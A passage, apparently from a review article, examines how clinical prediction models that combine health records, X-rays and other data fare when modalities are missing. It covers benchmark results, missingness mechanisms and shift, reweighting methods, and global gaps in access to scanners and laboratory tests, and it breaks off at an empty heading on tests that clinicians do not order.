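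Fusion models may have a smaller advantage on the full cohort simply because most stays have no X-ray, so the smaller advantage doesn't show that they harm patients without one. If the best model gained 0.023 in AUPRC on the 27% of stays with an X-ray and nothing on the rest, its overall gain would be about 0.006, compared with the observed 0.009. This is only a rough check, because AUPRC is not an average over patients. The models were also trained on the full cohort, including stays with missing data, so even those designed for complete data could have adapted.

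The scores reported by Yin and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that designs made for missing modalities are essential. The researchers name MedFuse, M3Care and HEALNet as examples that beat both the Transformer and the complete-data methods in most cases. MedFuse had the highest AUROC for death (0.874, level with DrFuse) and the best results on length of stay. But MedFuse and HEALNet were behind the Transformer at identifying conditions, and InfoReg, a complete-data method, had the best AUPRC for death. InfoReg slows learning from the health record early in training so that the X-ray encoder has time to develop. AUG, which repeatedly strengthens the weaker modality, also did well. The evidence is stronger for preventing one modality from dominating than for any special way of handling missing modalities.

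CareBench also includes a controlled experiment that raises the share of missing X-rays from 0% to 80%. Yin and colleagues don't say whether they changed the training data as well as the test data. But they credit the better methods with making the X-ray encoder learn "during training despite its scarcity", which implies that this is a matched-gap test, with the same share of X-rays missing in training and testing.

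Losses were modest as X-rays were removed, with the plotted AUPRC for identifying conditions staying roughly between 0.45 and 0.50. None of the six methods shown lost more than about 0.05, even with 80% of X-rays missing. InfoReg and AUG lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, even though only DrFuse and M3Care were made for missing modalities. *Fusion or Confusion?* found a similar pattern on Symile-MIMIC, where three elaborate methods for missing modalities did not reliably beat a simple baseline at any rate of missing data.

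### When an extra modality adds little

These small differences support an objection to the first premise. If an X-ray adds only 0.023 to AUPRC, a patient without one loses very little, and missing modalities are mostly a theoretical concern.

Results vary widely between conditions, which the average doesn't show. The next table shows AUPRC for eight of the 25 conditions in CareBench, on the stays with an X-ray. The column for both modalities uses InfoReg, which had the best average rank across the 25.

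| Condition | Record only | X-ray only | Both | Gain over record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.694 | +0.186 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.406 | +0.096 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.487 | 0.515 | 0.550 | +0.063 |
| Heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | +0.037 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.493 | +0.023 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.574 | +0.008 |
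| Respiratory failure | 0.664 | 0.587 | 0.664 | 0.000 |
| Diabetes with complications | 0.601 | 0.215 | 0.586 | −0.015 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the signs of each disease appear. Heart failure and chronic lung disease change the shape of the heart and lungs, which is visible on an X-ray, while the record contains the risk factors and laboratory results. Sepsis mostly shows up in vital signs and blood tests. The large gain for conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical system, is more surprising. X-rays may help because they show implanted pacemakers, in which case the model is partly detecting a treatment the patient has already had.

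For the man with a fever and fast breathing, the accuracy lost without an X-ray would depend on the question. In this dataset, adding an X-ray does not help models identify respiratory failure. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* found that X-rays helped, but its models predicted the failure in advance, which is a different task. If the hospital wanted to know whether he has chronic lung disease, the missing X-ray would lower the AUPRC by about a quarter.

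The objection also applies only to information loss. A model trained on complete inputs can depend heavily on a modality that adds very little, as the heart-sound classifier AudioFuse did with the waveform. A small gain from fusion is a good reason to build a simpler model, but it doesn't ensure that a model already built on both inputs will work with one.

A modality can look redundant because another was derived from it. In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect glaucoma from eye photographs and clinical notes. Its AUROC was 0.850 with both and 0.855 with the notes alone, but such notes often contain phrases like "suspected glaucoma", which a clinician may write after examining the eye. Similarly, their model for fluid around the lungs scored 0.966 with both the chest X-ray and the radiology report and 0.964 with the report alone, but, as in IU-XRay, the report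 is based on the X-ray.

### Two cancer studies

In cancer, the value of one modality depends on what other data the patient has. In a study that is mainly a natural-gap test, Mendes and colleagues predicted death from the disease in 1,365 lung-cancer patients and survival to one year in 618 kidney-cancer patients. They compared a model using only clinical information with one that also used images and gene activity. They then repeated the comparison after hiding the tumour's stage, which describes its size and its spread to lymph nodes and other organs.

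| AUROC | Clinical information | Clinical, images and gene activity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, stage available | 0.716 | 0.760 | +0.044 |
| Lung, stage hidden | 0.582 | 0.712 | +0.130 |
| Kidney, stage available | 0.862 | 0.826 | −0.037 |
| Kidney, stage hidden | 0.630 | 0.747 | +0.117 |

When the cancer stage was available, the extra modalities helped somewhat in lung cancer but not in kidney cancer, where the difference was within the variation between test rounds. When the stage was hidden, they helped a lot in both. Images and gene activity evidently contain much of the same information as the stage, so they matter most to patients whose stage nobody recorded.

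Mendes and colleagues also ran a removal test, hiding the stage only at prediction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors classified correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. In kidney cancer, the clinical model fell from 81% to 60%, and the model with all the modalities fell from 81% to 67%. That left the two models seven points apart, although scores varied by five to nine points between test rounds.

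The study provides little evidence about how much accuracy is lost when a scan is missing. Nearly all the lung-cancer patients had microscope slides, but only 71 had a CT scan and 33 had a PET scan, so most of the benefit from "images" in that group must come from slides.

A prostate-cancer competition gives the strongest evidence for the objection. In *CHIMERA Challenge* (Spaans, Chia and colleagues, 2026), teams predicted how soon cancer would return after surgery to remove the prostate, as measured by a rise in prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood. They could use MRI scans, microscope slides and 13 clinical variables, and could train on 95 patients. The organisers scored the entries on 149 other patients with the C-index, which resembles AUROC and is the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one whose cancer returns sooner.

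Six teams submitted final models. The three that used only the clinical variables ranked highest, scoring 0.728 to 0.740. The three that added slides, or slides and MRI, scored 0.689 to 0.720. With so few training patients, the larger models probably overfitted. The winning team first built a model with slides, which scored 0.877 on the team's internal test but 0.645 on the organisers' validation set. It then submitted a model without slides.

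However, ten of the 13 clinical variables came from a pathologist's examination of the removed prostate, so they include an expert's summary of the same slides. To test how much the clinical models relied on these ten variables, Spaans and colleagues replaced them with random valid values at prediction. They avoided zeros because a zero can mean that the cancer has not spread, so it is not a neutral placeholder. The three models' scores fell to between 0.49 and 0.55, about the level of guessing. When the teams with multimodal models retrained them without the ten variables, the scores fell by at most 0.039.

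The organisers take this as a sign that multimodal models are more robust, but the multimodal models were retrained, while the clinical models were given misleading values without retraining. One team made a fairer comparison by retraining its multimodal model on different combinations of inputs.

| Inputs in training and testing | C-index |
|---|---|
| Slides, MRI and all 13 variables | 0.715 |
| Slides and all 13 variables | 0.708 |
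| All 13 variables | 0.683 |
| Slides, MRI, age, PSA and earlier treatment | 0.676 |
| Slides | 0.646 |
| Age, PSA and earlier treatment | 0.506 |
| MRI | 0.460 |

Leaving out MRI lowered the model's score by a negligible 0.007. Leaving out the pathologist's variables lowered it by 0.039 when the slides and MRI were still available, and removing those as well reduced its predictions to chance level. The organisers' conclusion that slides can partly replace the pathologist's variables therefore still holds in the fairer test, at least for this model. With 149 patients, of whom 45 had a recurrence, differences of a few hundredths are not reliable.

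For this prediction, a hospital without an MRI scanner would lose almost no accuracy, but a hospital without a pathology laboratory would lose both the slides and the variables derived from them. Tests that delete one modality from patients who have all the others don't measure this joint loss.

The competition's scores also leave out 552 of the 819 patients whom the organisers first considered. The organisers excluded these patients either because a modality was incomplete or unavailable, or because anonymised records from different departments could not be linked with enough certainty. A complete-input model that returned nothing for such patients would have a coverage of 33%. The three winning models needed no scans or digitised slides, and could have made a prediction for any patient with a pathology report and a few basic details.

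## What an absent test can mean

In many experiments on missing modalities, researchers deleted data that patients had, often at random. In ordinary care, an X-ray is missing for a reason, which may be related to how ill the patient is. A patient whose doctor saw no need for an X-ray is probably healthier than average, but a patient who could not afford one may not be. The reason affects whether a model can learn anything from the missing X-ray, and whether what it learns at one hospital holds at another.

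### Three missingness mechanisms

A missingness mechanism is the process that determines which data are absent. Statisticians still sort these mechanisms into the three categories Donald Rubin set out in 1976, according to what the probability of absence depends on.

Data are missing completely at random if they are equally likely to be missing for every patient, whatever the patient's health. This happens, for example, when a storage fault corrupts one X-ray file in fifty at random.

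Data are missing at random if the probability that they are missing depends only on information the hospital has recorded. Suppose a hospital records everyone's oxygen level, then X-rays 90% of patients with a low level and 10% of the rest. Among patients with the same oxygen level, those with and without an X-ray are alike on average, even though the X-rays are not missing randomly in the everyday sense.

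Data are missing not at random if the probability that a value is missing depends on something unrecorded, which may be the value itself. A doctor might order an X-ray because a patient looks grey and cannot finish a sentence, but record neither observation. If two patients' records are otherwise identical, the one without an X-ray is then usually healthier.

Let M = 1 if the X-ray is absent, let R be the recorded data, and let U be everything unrecorded, including what the X-ray would have shown.

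| Mechanism | P(M = 1 given R and U) equals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(M = 1) | A storage fault corrupts some files |
| Missing at random | P(M = 1 given R) | Staff order X-rays according to the recorded oxygen level |
| Missing not at random | Neither of these, because U still matters | A doctor orders X-rays for patients who look ill |

The same cause of missing data can fall into different categories, depending on what the record contains. If patients miss X-rays because of their insurance, the X-rays are missing at random when the record includes insurance status and may be missing not at random when it doesn't. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers cannot distinguish these two mechanisms using the data alone. They need to know how the hospital works.

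Even data that are missing at random can be informative, because the training data include the outcome. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from several facts, including whether the patient takes blood-thinning drugs. Patients with a severe brain injury often cannot say which drugs they take. The training data record who had the injury, so a gap that depends only on the injury counts as missing at random. When the model makes a prediction, the outcome is unknown, and the gap is evidence of an injury.

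### Three patients with the same blank

Three patients have no chest X-ray. The first has a cold, and her doctor listened to her lungs and saw no need for an X-ray. The second has a cough that worried his doctor, but he could not pay for the test. The third goes to a rural clinic that has no X-ray machine. If a model receives only a row of zeros or a flag for a missing X-ray, its X-ray input is the same for all three patients.

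The missing X-ray is reassuring only for the woman with the cold. The man who could not pay may have an above-average risk, because his doctor was worried enough to want the test. At the rural clinic, a missing X-ray gives no information about any individual, because every patient there lacks one. It is similarly uninformative for the man with a fever whose hospital had a broken machine. A model that had learned that patients without X-rays usually do well would lower his predicted risk because of an equipment fault.

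Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways that clinical data can go missing. Some patients have limited access to care because of insurance, distance or inflexible working hours. Some are missed by guidelines based on studies of other groups, such as a screening rule that relies on symptoms typical in men but not in women. And clinicians may order or record a test only if they expect an abnormal result. In this last case, a missing result suggests that the patient is healthy, but in the first two, a very sick patient can go without the test.

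### Why absence can predict the outcome

Doctors order more tests when they are worried, and their worry may rest on things missing from the record, such as a patient's pallor or a relative's account. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists graded class 4 (severe, life-threatening disease) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as those graded class 1 (healthy).

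Sicker patients can have more measurements and also more kinds of test missing. Jeanselme and colleagues examined 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records. During the first day, patients who died within about a week had an average of 7.57 test orders, compared with 5.68 for those who survived. But the patients who died had results for fewer kinds of test, an average of 37.2 out of 67 compared with 40.8. Doctors seem to have repeated a narrower set of tests on them.

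A model can use the pattern of missing tests, whatever the direction of the association. Jeanselme and colleagues filled in the missing results and trained a logistic regression to predict survival over the following week. Adding a flag for each absent test raised its AUROC from 0.738 to 0.786. They also cite earlier research in which the presence of a test was more informative about the outcome than its result.

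### A model that learns from the availability pattern

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) applied this idea to whole modalities. They studied 20,000 adults from MIMIC-IV who left hospital alive after their first recorded admission. Every patient had a structured record, but only 12,970 had a discharge summary, 12,793 a radiology report and 1,367 a usable chest X-ray. The model predicts three events after discharge: readmission within 30 days, intensive care within 90 days and death within 90 days.

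The method has four main steps:

1. A separate model for each modality makes its own predictions from whatever data the patient has.
2. A small neural network converts the patient's availability pattern into a list of numbers. The fusion network uses that list to strengthen or weaken each modality's contribution and masks the absent ones.
3. During training, the program hides a modality that the patient does have and learns to reconstruct its condensed form from the others.
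4. After training, the researchers take patients whom the model has not trained on and calculate its average error for each pattern. If the error is large enough, they add it to later predictions for that pattern.

In their illustration of the last step, the model underestimates readmission risk by 8 percentage points among patients with only a structured record. The correction therefore raises a predicted risk of 30% to 38% for a new patient who also has only a structured record.

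Outcomes differed between patterns. The table shows outcome rates in the whole cohort and the model's AUROC on the 4,000 test patients. It leaves out 74 patients who had an X-ray but no discharge summary.

| Modalities available | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | Intensive care within 90 days | AUROC for readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 4,734 | 13.4% | 1.4% | 0.723 |
| Record and radiology report | 2,222 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.820 |
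| Record and discharge summary | 2,468 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.665 |
| Record, report and summary | 9,209 | 14.4% | 4.6% | 0.809 |
| All four, including X-ray | 1,293 | 20.7% | 7.1% | 0.822 |

Patients with all four modalities went to intensive care five times as often as patients with only a record. Readmission followed a less regular pattern and was rarest among those with a radiology report but no discharge summary. The AUROCs come from different groups of patients, so the low score for patients with a discharge summary doesn't show that summaries make the model's predictions worse.

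Over the whole test set, the AUROC for readmission was 0.773, against 0.741 for the best of 13 other methods. For intensive care it was 0.868 against 0.845, and for death 0.957 against 0.950. A basic version that only joined the modalities scored 0.706 for readmission. Adding the pattern-based fusion raised this to 0.735, the reconstruction step to 0.758, and the final correction and calibration to 0.773. The fusion step also introduced attention between modalities, so its gain of 0.029 does not isolate the effect of the pattern.

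A more serious problem with interpreting the pattern as a clinical signal is that the X-rays come from a separate collection. It covers patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, while the cohort runs from 2008 to 2019. A patient admitted in 2018 therefore counts as having no X-ray, even if a doctor ordered one. What the model learns from a missing X-ray partly reflects how the researchers who built the database linked their files. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that availability reflects this coverage as well as clinical decisions. They describe the correction in the last step as the effect of a treatment, but an average error cannot separate the effect of a doctor's decision from that of a gap in the collection.

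### The case for using absence, and the case against

Catoire and colleagues show that a patient with missing data can have two different predictions. A pattern-blind prediction is the risk given only the recorded values. A pattern-aware prediction is the risk given the recorded values and which values are missing. The two are equal only if, among patients with the same recorded values, which values are missing is unrelated to the outcome.

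The best possible pattern-aware prediction has an average error no larger than that of the best pattern-blind one, because it uses more information. Pattern-aware prediction also needs weaker assumptions. With enough patients, training a separate model for each availability pattern gives the right risks under any of the three mechanisms, as long as the mechanism stays the same. In simulations by Catoire and colleagues, with up to 70% of one predictor's values missing, methods of this kind came close to the lowest achievable error in all five scenarios.

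A pattern-blind prediction is harder to learn. To estimate the risk of everyone with a certain X-ray finding, a developer needs to know what happened to people who would have had that finding but were never X-rayed. Developers can't identify those people in any dataset, so they have to make an assumption, usually that the X-rays are missing at random.

One practical objection to pattern-aware models is that some patterns are rare. In the cohort of Liang and colleagues, only five patients had a record and an X-ray but no text, and all five returned to hospital within 30 days. A model that used this rate directly would give the next such patient a 100% risk of readmission.

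*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats the pattern of missing tests as a bias to remove. In one Alzheimer's dataset, for example, brain scans are often missing for patients with advanced dementia because of enrolment restrictions. A model could learn to associate a missing scan with dementia, but that association would be useless in a clinic with different rules. The method averages over the patterns of missing tests found in the data to discourage the model from relying on the patient's own pattern. It raised AUPRC for predicting death by up to 3.19%.

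Both approaches improved scores on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that such scores cannot settle the disagreement. In a single database, the same ordering habits and archive gaps affect the data of both training and test patients. The important question is whether the reasons for absence stay the same when another hospital uses the model.

### When the mechanism changes

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the term missingness shift for a change in the missingness mechanism, the process that determines which data are missing, between the place where a model is trained and the place where it makes predictions. The definition assumes that the patient population is the same in both places.

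Suppose a hospital with a scanner admits 1,000 patients. The staff scan the 500 who look ill, whose risk of the disease is 20%, but not the 500 who look well, whose risk is 4%. A model that uses only whether a patient was scanned learns to predict a 4% risk for anyone without a scan. A clinic without a scanner then uses the model for 1,000 patients with the same mix of higher and lower risk.

| | Hospital with a scanner | Clinic without a scanner |
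|---|---|---|
| Patients who look ill | 500 scanned, 100 cases | 500 not scanned, 100 cases |
| Patients who look well | 500 not scanned, 20 cases | 500 not scanned, 20 cases |
| Cases predicted | 100 + 20 = 120 | 1,000 × 4% = 40 |
| Cases that occur | 120 | 120 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at the hospital but predicts only a third of the expected cases at the clinic. If both sites flag patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, the hospital flags 500 patients, including 100 of its 120 cases (83% sensitivity), and the clinic flags nobody. The model can also overestimate risk. At a clinic that scans all 1,000 patients, it would predict 200 cases.

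A pattern-blind model would give every patient a risk of 12%, and so correctly predict 120 cases in all three places. But it could not rank patients at the original hospital, where the presence of a scan alone gives an AUROC of 0.69. Catoire and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the information in the pattern and the risk that the pattern will change. The simulations in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) let the mechanism differ between development, validation and use, whereas earlier studies mostly held it constant.

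Better records can sometimes remove the trade-off. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a flag marks each absent value, and values go missing completely at random or depending only on data that are never missing, then the correct risk for each combination of values and flags is the same in both places. In the example, if a nurse recorded whether each patient looks ill, a model could learn a risk of 20% for ill-looking patients and 4% for the others, and apply those risks anywhere.

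However, the hospital scanned every patient who looked ill. Looking ill and having a scan always occur together in its data, so the model cannot learn which of the two is related to the disease. It could learn this if, say, 50 of the 500 ill-looking patients had missed their scan for unrelated reasons.

Many records don't have the flag either. Zhou and colleagues worked with a healthcare provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19. Its records listed 40.5% of them as vaccinated, while national data put the region's adult vaccination rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium and nobody had told the provider, so the same entry could mean "not vaccinated" or "not reported". If the provider had added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would have risen without any change in anyone's health.

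Without flags, the error after a shift has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues show this with two related tests, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is always present in training and always absent afterwards. In one case that fits their proof, the outcome is 3x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, and x₂ is −3x₁ plus separate variation. The effects of x₁ cancel out, so the outcome has a variance of 2, and always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 2. A model trained on both tests learns the correct weights of 3 and 1. Once x₁ is missing and the program sets it to 0, the model's prediction is just x₂ and its error is 10, so doctors would do much better to ignore it. A model refitted to x₂ would have an error of 1.9, so almost the whole loss is mismatch loss.

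### Measuring what a modality is worth

A shift in which data are missing also affects decisions about whether to buy a scanner or order a test more often. Researchers usually judge the value of a modality by comparing models with and without it on patients who have every modality. But these patients are a selected group. If the comparison persuades hospitals to order more tests, the additional tests will go to patients who were not in that group.

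Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, propose a correction that estimates what a modality would contribute if every patient had it. It uses a long-established statistical method, inverse probability weighting, in which each complete patient stands in for similar patients with missing data:

1. Train a model to estimate each patient's probability of having complete data, using information that the hospital records for everyone.
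2. Give each complete patient a weight of 1 divided by that probability. A patient with a 5% chance of having an X-ray gets a weight of 20, and a patient with an 80% chance gets 1.25.
3. Train the models with and without the extra modality on the complete patients, and multiply each patient's error by their weight.
4. Apply the same weights when testing the models. In simulations, the estimates were closest to the truth when both training and testing used them.

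The correction assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that the recorded information fully explains who has the test. It also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of having complete data, which statisticians call positivity. The hospital with the scanner violates positivity because it never scans patients who look well, so weighting cannot recover what their scans would have shown.

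Choi and colleagues demonstrate the problem on 10,000 artificial rows with two tests, each giving 0 or 1 with equal probability. Depending on the rule, the outcome is 1 if both tests are 1 (AND), at least one is (OR), or exactly one is (XOR). The second test and the outcome are missing from about half of the rows, with a probability that depends on the first test. The published formula makes them more likely to be missing when the first test is 1, but the published scores fit the reverse, with both kept in 80% of rows where the first test is 1 and 20% where it is 0.

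Under AND, each of the four combinations of results starts with 2,500 rows. The deletion leaves 2,000 rows in each combination where the first test is 1 and 500 in each where it is 0. In the full data, the first test is 0 for two-thirds of the non-cases, so it separates them from the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83). Among the complete rows, it is 0 for only one-third of the non-cases, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67. Weighting the complete rows by 1/0.8 = 1.25 where the first test is 1 and by 1/0.2 = 5 where it is 0 brings each combination back to 2,500 weighted rows.

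| AUROC | First test: all rows | First test: complete rows | First test: weighted | Second test: all rows | Second test: complete rows | Second test: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| OR | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| XOR | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

With both tests, the AUROC is 1.00 in every case, so the second test adds 1 minus the AUROC of the first test alone. Under AND, the second test appears to add 0.34 among the complete rows but really adds 0.17. Under OR, it appears to add 0.05 but really adds 0.16. Evaluating only the complete rows can therefore make a test look twice as useful as it is, or about a third as useful. Under XOR, the second test alone has no predictive value across all rows but scores 0.80 among the complete ones, because most of those have a first test of 1, and in them the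 outcome is always the opposite of the second test.

When Choi and colleagues made absence depend on unrecorded information instead, weighting did not correct the scores. Under OR, they were 0.78 and 0.95 both before and after weighting, while the true values were 0.84 and 0.83. Nothing in the weighting procedure indicated that its main assumption was false.

Their medical example is structural heart disease, a group of conditions that doctors usually diagnose with a heart ultrasound. They studied 98,397 adults at Columbia University's medical centre who had both an ECG and a heart ultrasound within a year. Only 12,587 of them (12.8%) had a chest X-ray. They estimated each patient's chance of having an X-ray from the patient's ECG, age and sex.

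After weighting, the AUROC was 0.82 for the ECG alone, 0.73 for the X-ray alone and 0.83 for both. Choi and colleagues also divided the information about the diagnosis into what only one test contains, what both contain, and what appears only when the two are combined. The share unique to the X-ray fell from about 5% before weighting to 1.8% after. Choi and colleagues concluded that chest X-rays are not independently useful for this diagnosis.

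The evidence that the correction mattered here is weaker than this suggests. The information unique to the X-ray was 0.01 bits both before and after weighting, so both analyses suggest that the X-ray adds little. Its share of the total fell because the estimate of the information common to both tests rose from 0.10 to 0.48 bits. That puts the total at 0.57 bits, more than three-quarters of the uncertainty in a diagnosis that one patient in five has, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.83. It is also doubtful that an ECG, age and sex explain who gets a chest X-ray. A doctor might order one because of a cough, and Choi and colleagues mention insurance as a possible influence.

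In CareBench, the gain from fusion on stays with an X-ray doesn't show what an X-ray would have added for the other patients. Some of them may not have needed one, while others went without for different reasons. Weighting could extend the estimate to these patients if the records included the factors that determined who got an X-ray. For a clinic where nobody gets one, the estimate has to come from similar patients at better-equipped hospitals, so it also depends on the two groups being alike in ways that aren't recorded.

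## How infrastructure, cost and access decide which data exist

The second premise is that under-resourced patients lack modalities more often than other patients. A patient may lack a modality because the test is not available nearby, because they cannot pay for it or travel to it, because the clinician did not order it, or because the result is in another hospital's records, which the model cannot read. The evidence is strongest for missing equipment and hardest to interpret for differences in what clinicians order.

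### Tests that do not exist nearby

International figures on scanners usually come from IMAGINE, a database that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched in 2019. It covers more than 170 countries and territories and draws on health ministries, professional societies, published research and individual experts. Contributions are voluntary, and the IAEA warns that the accuracy of its estimates depends on them.

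*Global disparities in access to diagnostics and therapies* (Ruge, Verheyen and colleagues, 2026) uses densities from IMAGINE for MRI scanners, which give detailed images of soft tissue such as the brain, and PET-CT scanners, which show where a cancer has spread. The table also includes CT densities calculated from the IAEA's *Investment in Medical Imaging Scans Could Avert Millions of Cancer Deaths Globally* (2021), which gives one CT scanner per 25,000 people in high-income countries and one per 1.7 million in low-income countries.

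| Scanners per million people | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 40 | 0.6 | 68 to 1 |
| MRI | 27.10 | 0.18 | 150 to 1 |
| PET-CT | 3.43 | 0.01 | about 340 to 1 |

On average, one MRI scanner serves about 37,000 people in high-income countries and 5.6 million in low-income countries. If every scanner were used for 20 people a day, 300 days a year, high-income countries could provide one scan a year for every six people, and low-income countries one for every 900 or so.

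The PET-CT figure for low-income countries is rough because there are so few machines. *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* (Chetcuti and Chilungulo, 2025) gives the IAEA's count of MRI units as about 126 in low-income countries and 32,814 in high-income ones. At 0.18 units per million people, 126 units implies a low-income population of 700 million, so 0.01 PET-CT scanners per million would be about seven machines. *Global Challenges in the Provision of Theranostic Services* (Brink, Cerci and colleagues, 2025), also using IMAGINE, gives one PET scanner per 250 million people, which would be about three. Whether there are three machines or seven, almost nobody in these countries can have the scan.

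Upper-middle-income countries also have few PET-CT scanners, with 0.36 per million people, about a tenth of the high-income figure. In Africa, 20 of the 50 countries that belong to the IAEA have no nuclear medicine service, according to BASIC's *Nuclear Medicine Meeting Future Global Needs* (2026). A model that required a PET-CT scan would cover almost no patients in those 20 countries.

Counts of machines overstate how many patients can have a scan, because some machines don't work. Brink and colleagues report that many countries struggle to pay for maintenance contracts. Where there are few machines, service engineers often live abroad, so a repair can be delayed until an engineer and spare parts arrive. National statistics might still count a hospital as equipped when its one X-ray machine is broken, as it was for the man with a fever.

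Hospitals with working scanners also need radiologists to interpret the images. Malawi has about one consultant radiologist for every 7 million people, while the United Kingdom has one for every 14,471, according to Chetcuti and Chilungulo. Without a radiologist, a hospital has images but no reports. Fusion models that use radiology reports, such as the one Liang and colleagues built to predict readmission, would then be missing the text modality.

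### Gaps within countries

National averages hide differences between cities and rural areas. *Pediatric Stroke in Asia and Africa* (Pino, Widdershins and Mainali, 2026) gives an average of 2.61 CT scanners and 1.06 MRI scanners per million people in Africa, against 22.07 and 19.73 in Europe. Most of the advanced scanners in Ghana and Tanzania are near the largest cities, so rural areas have even fewer per person. Cancer care is similarly concentrated. Vietnam has five comprehensive cancer centres for about 100 million people, and Ruge and colleagues report that provincial hospitals in Thailand and Vietnam offer molecular tests for lung cancer less consistently than the leading hospitals.

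The review by Pino and colleagues includes one direct comparison of how many patients had a scan, which scanner counts don't measure. After a child has a stroke, doctors need images of the blood vessels to find out whether a diseased artery caused it. The share of children with stroke who had such imaging was 91% in Australia, 90% in Europe, 83% in the United States and 81% in Canada, but 55% in Asia and 52% in South America. Much of the published research from poorer regions comes from large urban hospitals, so the true shares there may be lower.

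Simple laboratory tests are missing too. The Lancet Commission on diagnostics found that 47% of the world's population has little or no access to diagnostics, according to Green Templeton College's *Transforming access to diagnostics* (2021). Scimex's *Half the world 'practicing medicine blind' without quality diagnosis services* explains that the Commission based this figure on tests that the World Health Organization recommends in pregnancy. These include syphilis tests, urine dipsticks, haemoglobin, blood glucose and ultrasound, which should all be available within two hours' travel. In primary care, only about 19% of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries have access to the simplest tests other than those for HIV and malaria.

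The Commission's estimate is a proxy, since access to pregnancy tests may not match access to the tests that a person with pneumonia or cancer needs. Research from 2026 still relies on it, including *Access barriers to in vitro diagnostics* (2026), which covers laboratory testing in Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and the Philippines. The paper describes the gaps in testing as largest in primary care, especially in rural areas, and attributes them to unreliable supply chains and shortages of money, trained staff and buildings. In rural Tanzania and Uganda, fewer than 10% of primary health facilities offer basic microbiology, according to *Diagnostic completeness* (2026).

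These gaps affect the health record, which most multimodal research assumes is available. The CareBench benchmark treats the X-ray as the modality that may be missing, because every patient in it had a usable health record. At a rural clinic, the record may contain age, sex, temperature and pulse, but no laboratory results.

A complete set of tests is also much rarer than any one of them. *Availability of essential diagnostics in ten low-income and middle-income countries* (2021) cites an earlier study in which only 2% of health facilities offered all eight tests it counted as essential. If each test were independently available in 60% of facilities, the average facility would have about five of the eight, but fewer than 2% would have all of them (0.6⁸ = 0.017). Almost no facility could then use a complete-input model that needed all eight, even though most could supply most of its inputs.

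Some tests also depend on others. In many parts of sub-Saharan Africa, doctors diagnose lung cancer from coughed-up cells or fluid around the lungs, because few hospitals can do scan-guided biopsies. Ruge and colleagues note that these samples can confirm cancer but often contain too little tissue for molecular tests. A hospital without guided biopsies therefore loses both the microscope slide and the gene data. This kind of joint loss made predictions much worse in the prostate-cancer competition.

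### Tests that patients cannot afford or reach

Patients may be unable to get a test that is available in their country. In many low-income countries, patients pay the whole cost of molecular testing themselves, and Ruge and colleagues report that it far exceeds the average monthly income. In much of Africa, hospitals that offer these tests send samples to outside laboratories, and the results take several weeks. If the results arrive after the doctor has chosen a treatment, they are a missing modality for any model meant to help with that choice.

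Distance adds to the cost. In Malawi, according to Chetcuti and Chilungulo, small health facilities can rarely image the brain, and free transfer to a larger hospital is uncommon, so the family usually pays for a long journey on poor and often unsafe roads. Clinicians have to rely mainly on the physical examination to decide whether to send a patient with a head injury, because the scan that would inform the decision is available only at the larger hospital.

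Among 331 high-risk patients in western Kenya, symptoms had lasted an average of eight months before diagnosis, and more than half had visited between seven and ten hospitals before a doctor confirmed lung cancer. A model used at the third hospital would have to make its prediction from whatever data that hospital had, which might not include the scan and biopsy the patient would eventually have. A dataset that researchers assembled at the last hospital would include both, but give little sign of how long the patient had gone without them.

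Insurance and location also matter in rich countries. Ross, Kalia and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of patient race on the use of diagnostic imaging*, analysed a national survey of 325,037 visits to US emergency departments between 2006 and 2016. After adjusting for age, sex, race, region and other factors, they found that the odds of a clinician ordering any imaging were 18% lower for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for patients with private insurance. The odds were also 18% lower for patients who were uninsured or whose insurance was unknown. If a privately insured patient had a 49% chance of imaging, a similar patient on Medicaid would have a 44% chance. Urban hospitals had 24% higher odds of ordering imaging than non-urban ones.

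These comparisons come close to this topic's definition of under-resourced patients because they use insurance and location directly. However, the survey recorded only which tests clinicians ordered, so it cannot distinguish a rural hospital with no scanner from one whose doctors used their scanner less, or a patient who refused a scan because of the bill from one whose doctor never suggested it.

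### Tests that clinicians do not order

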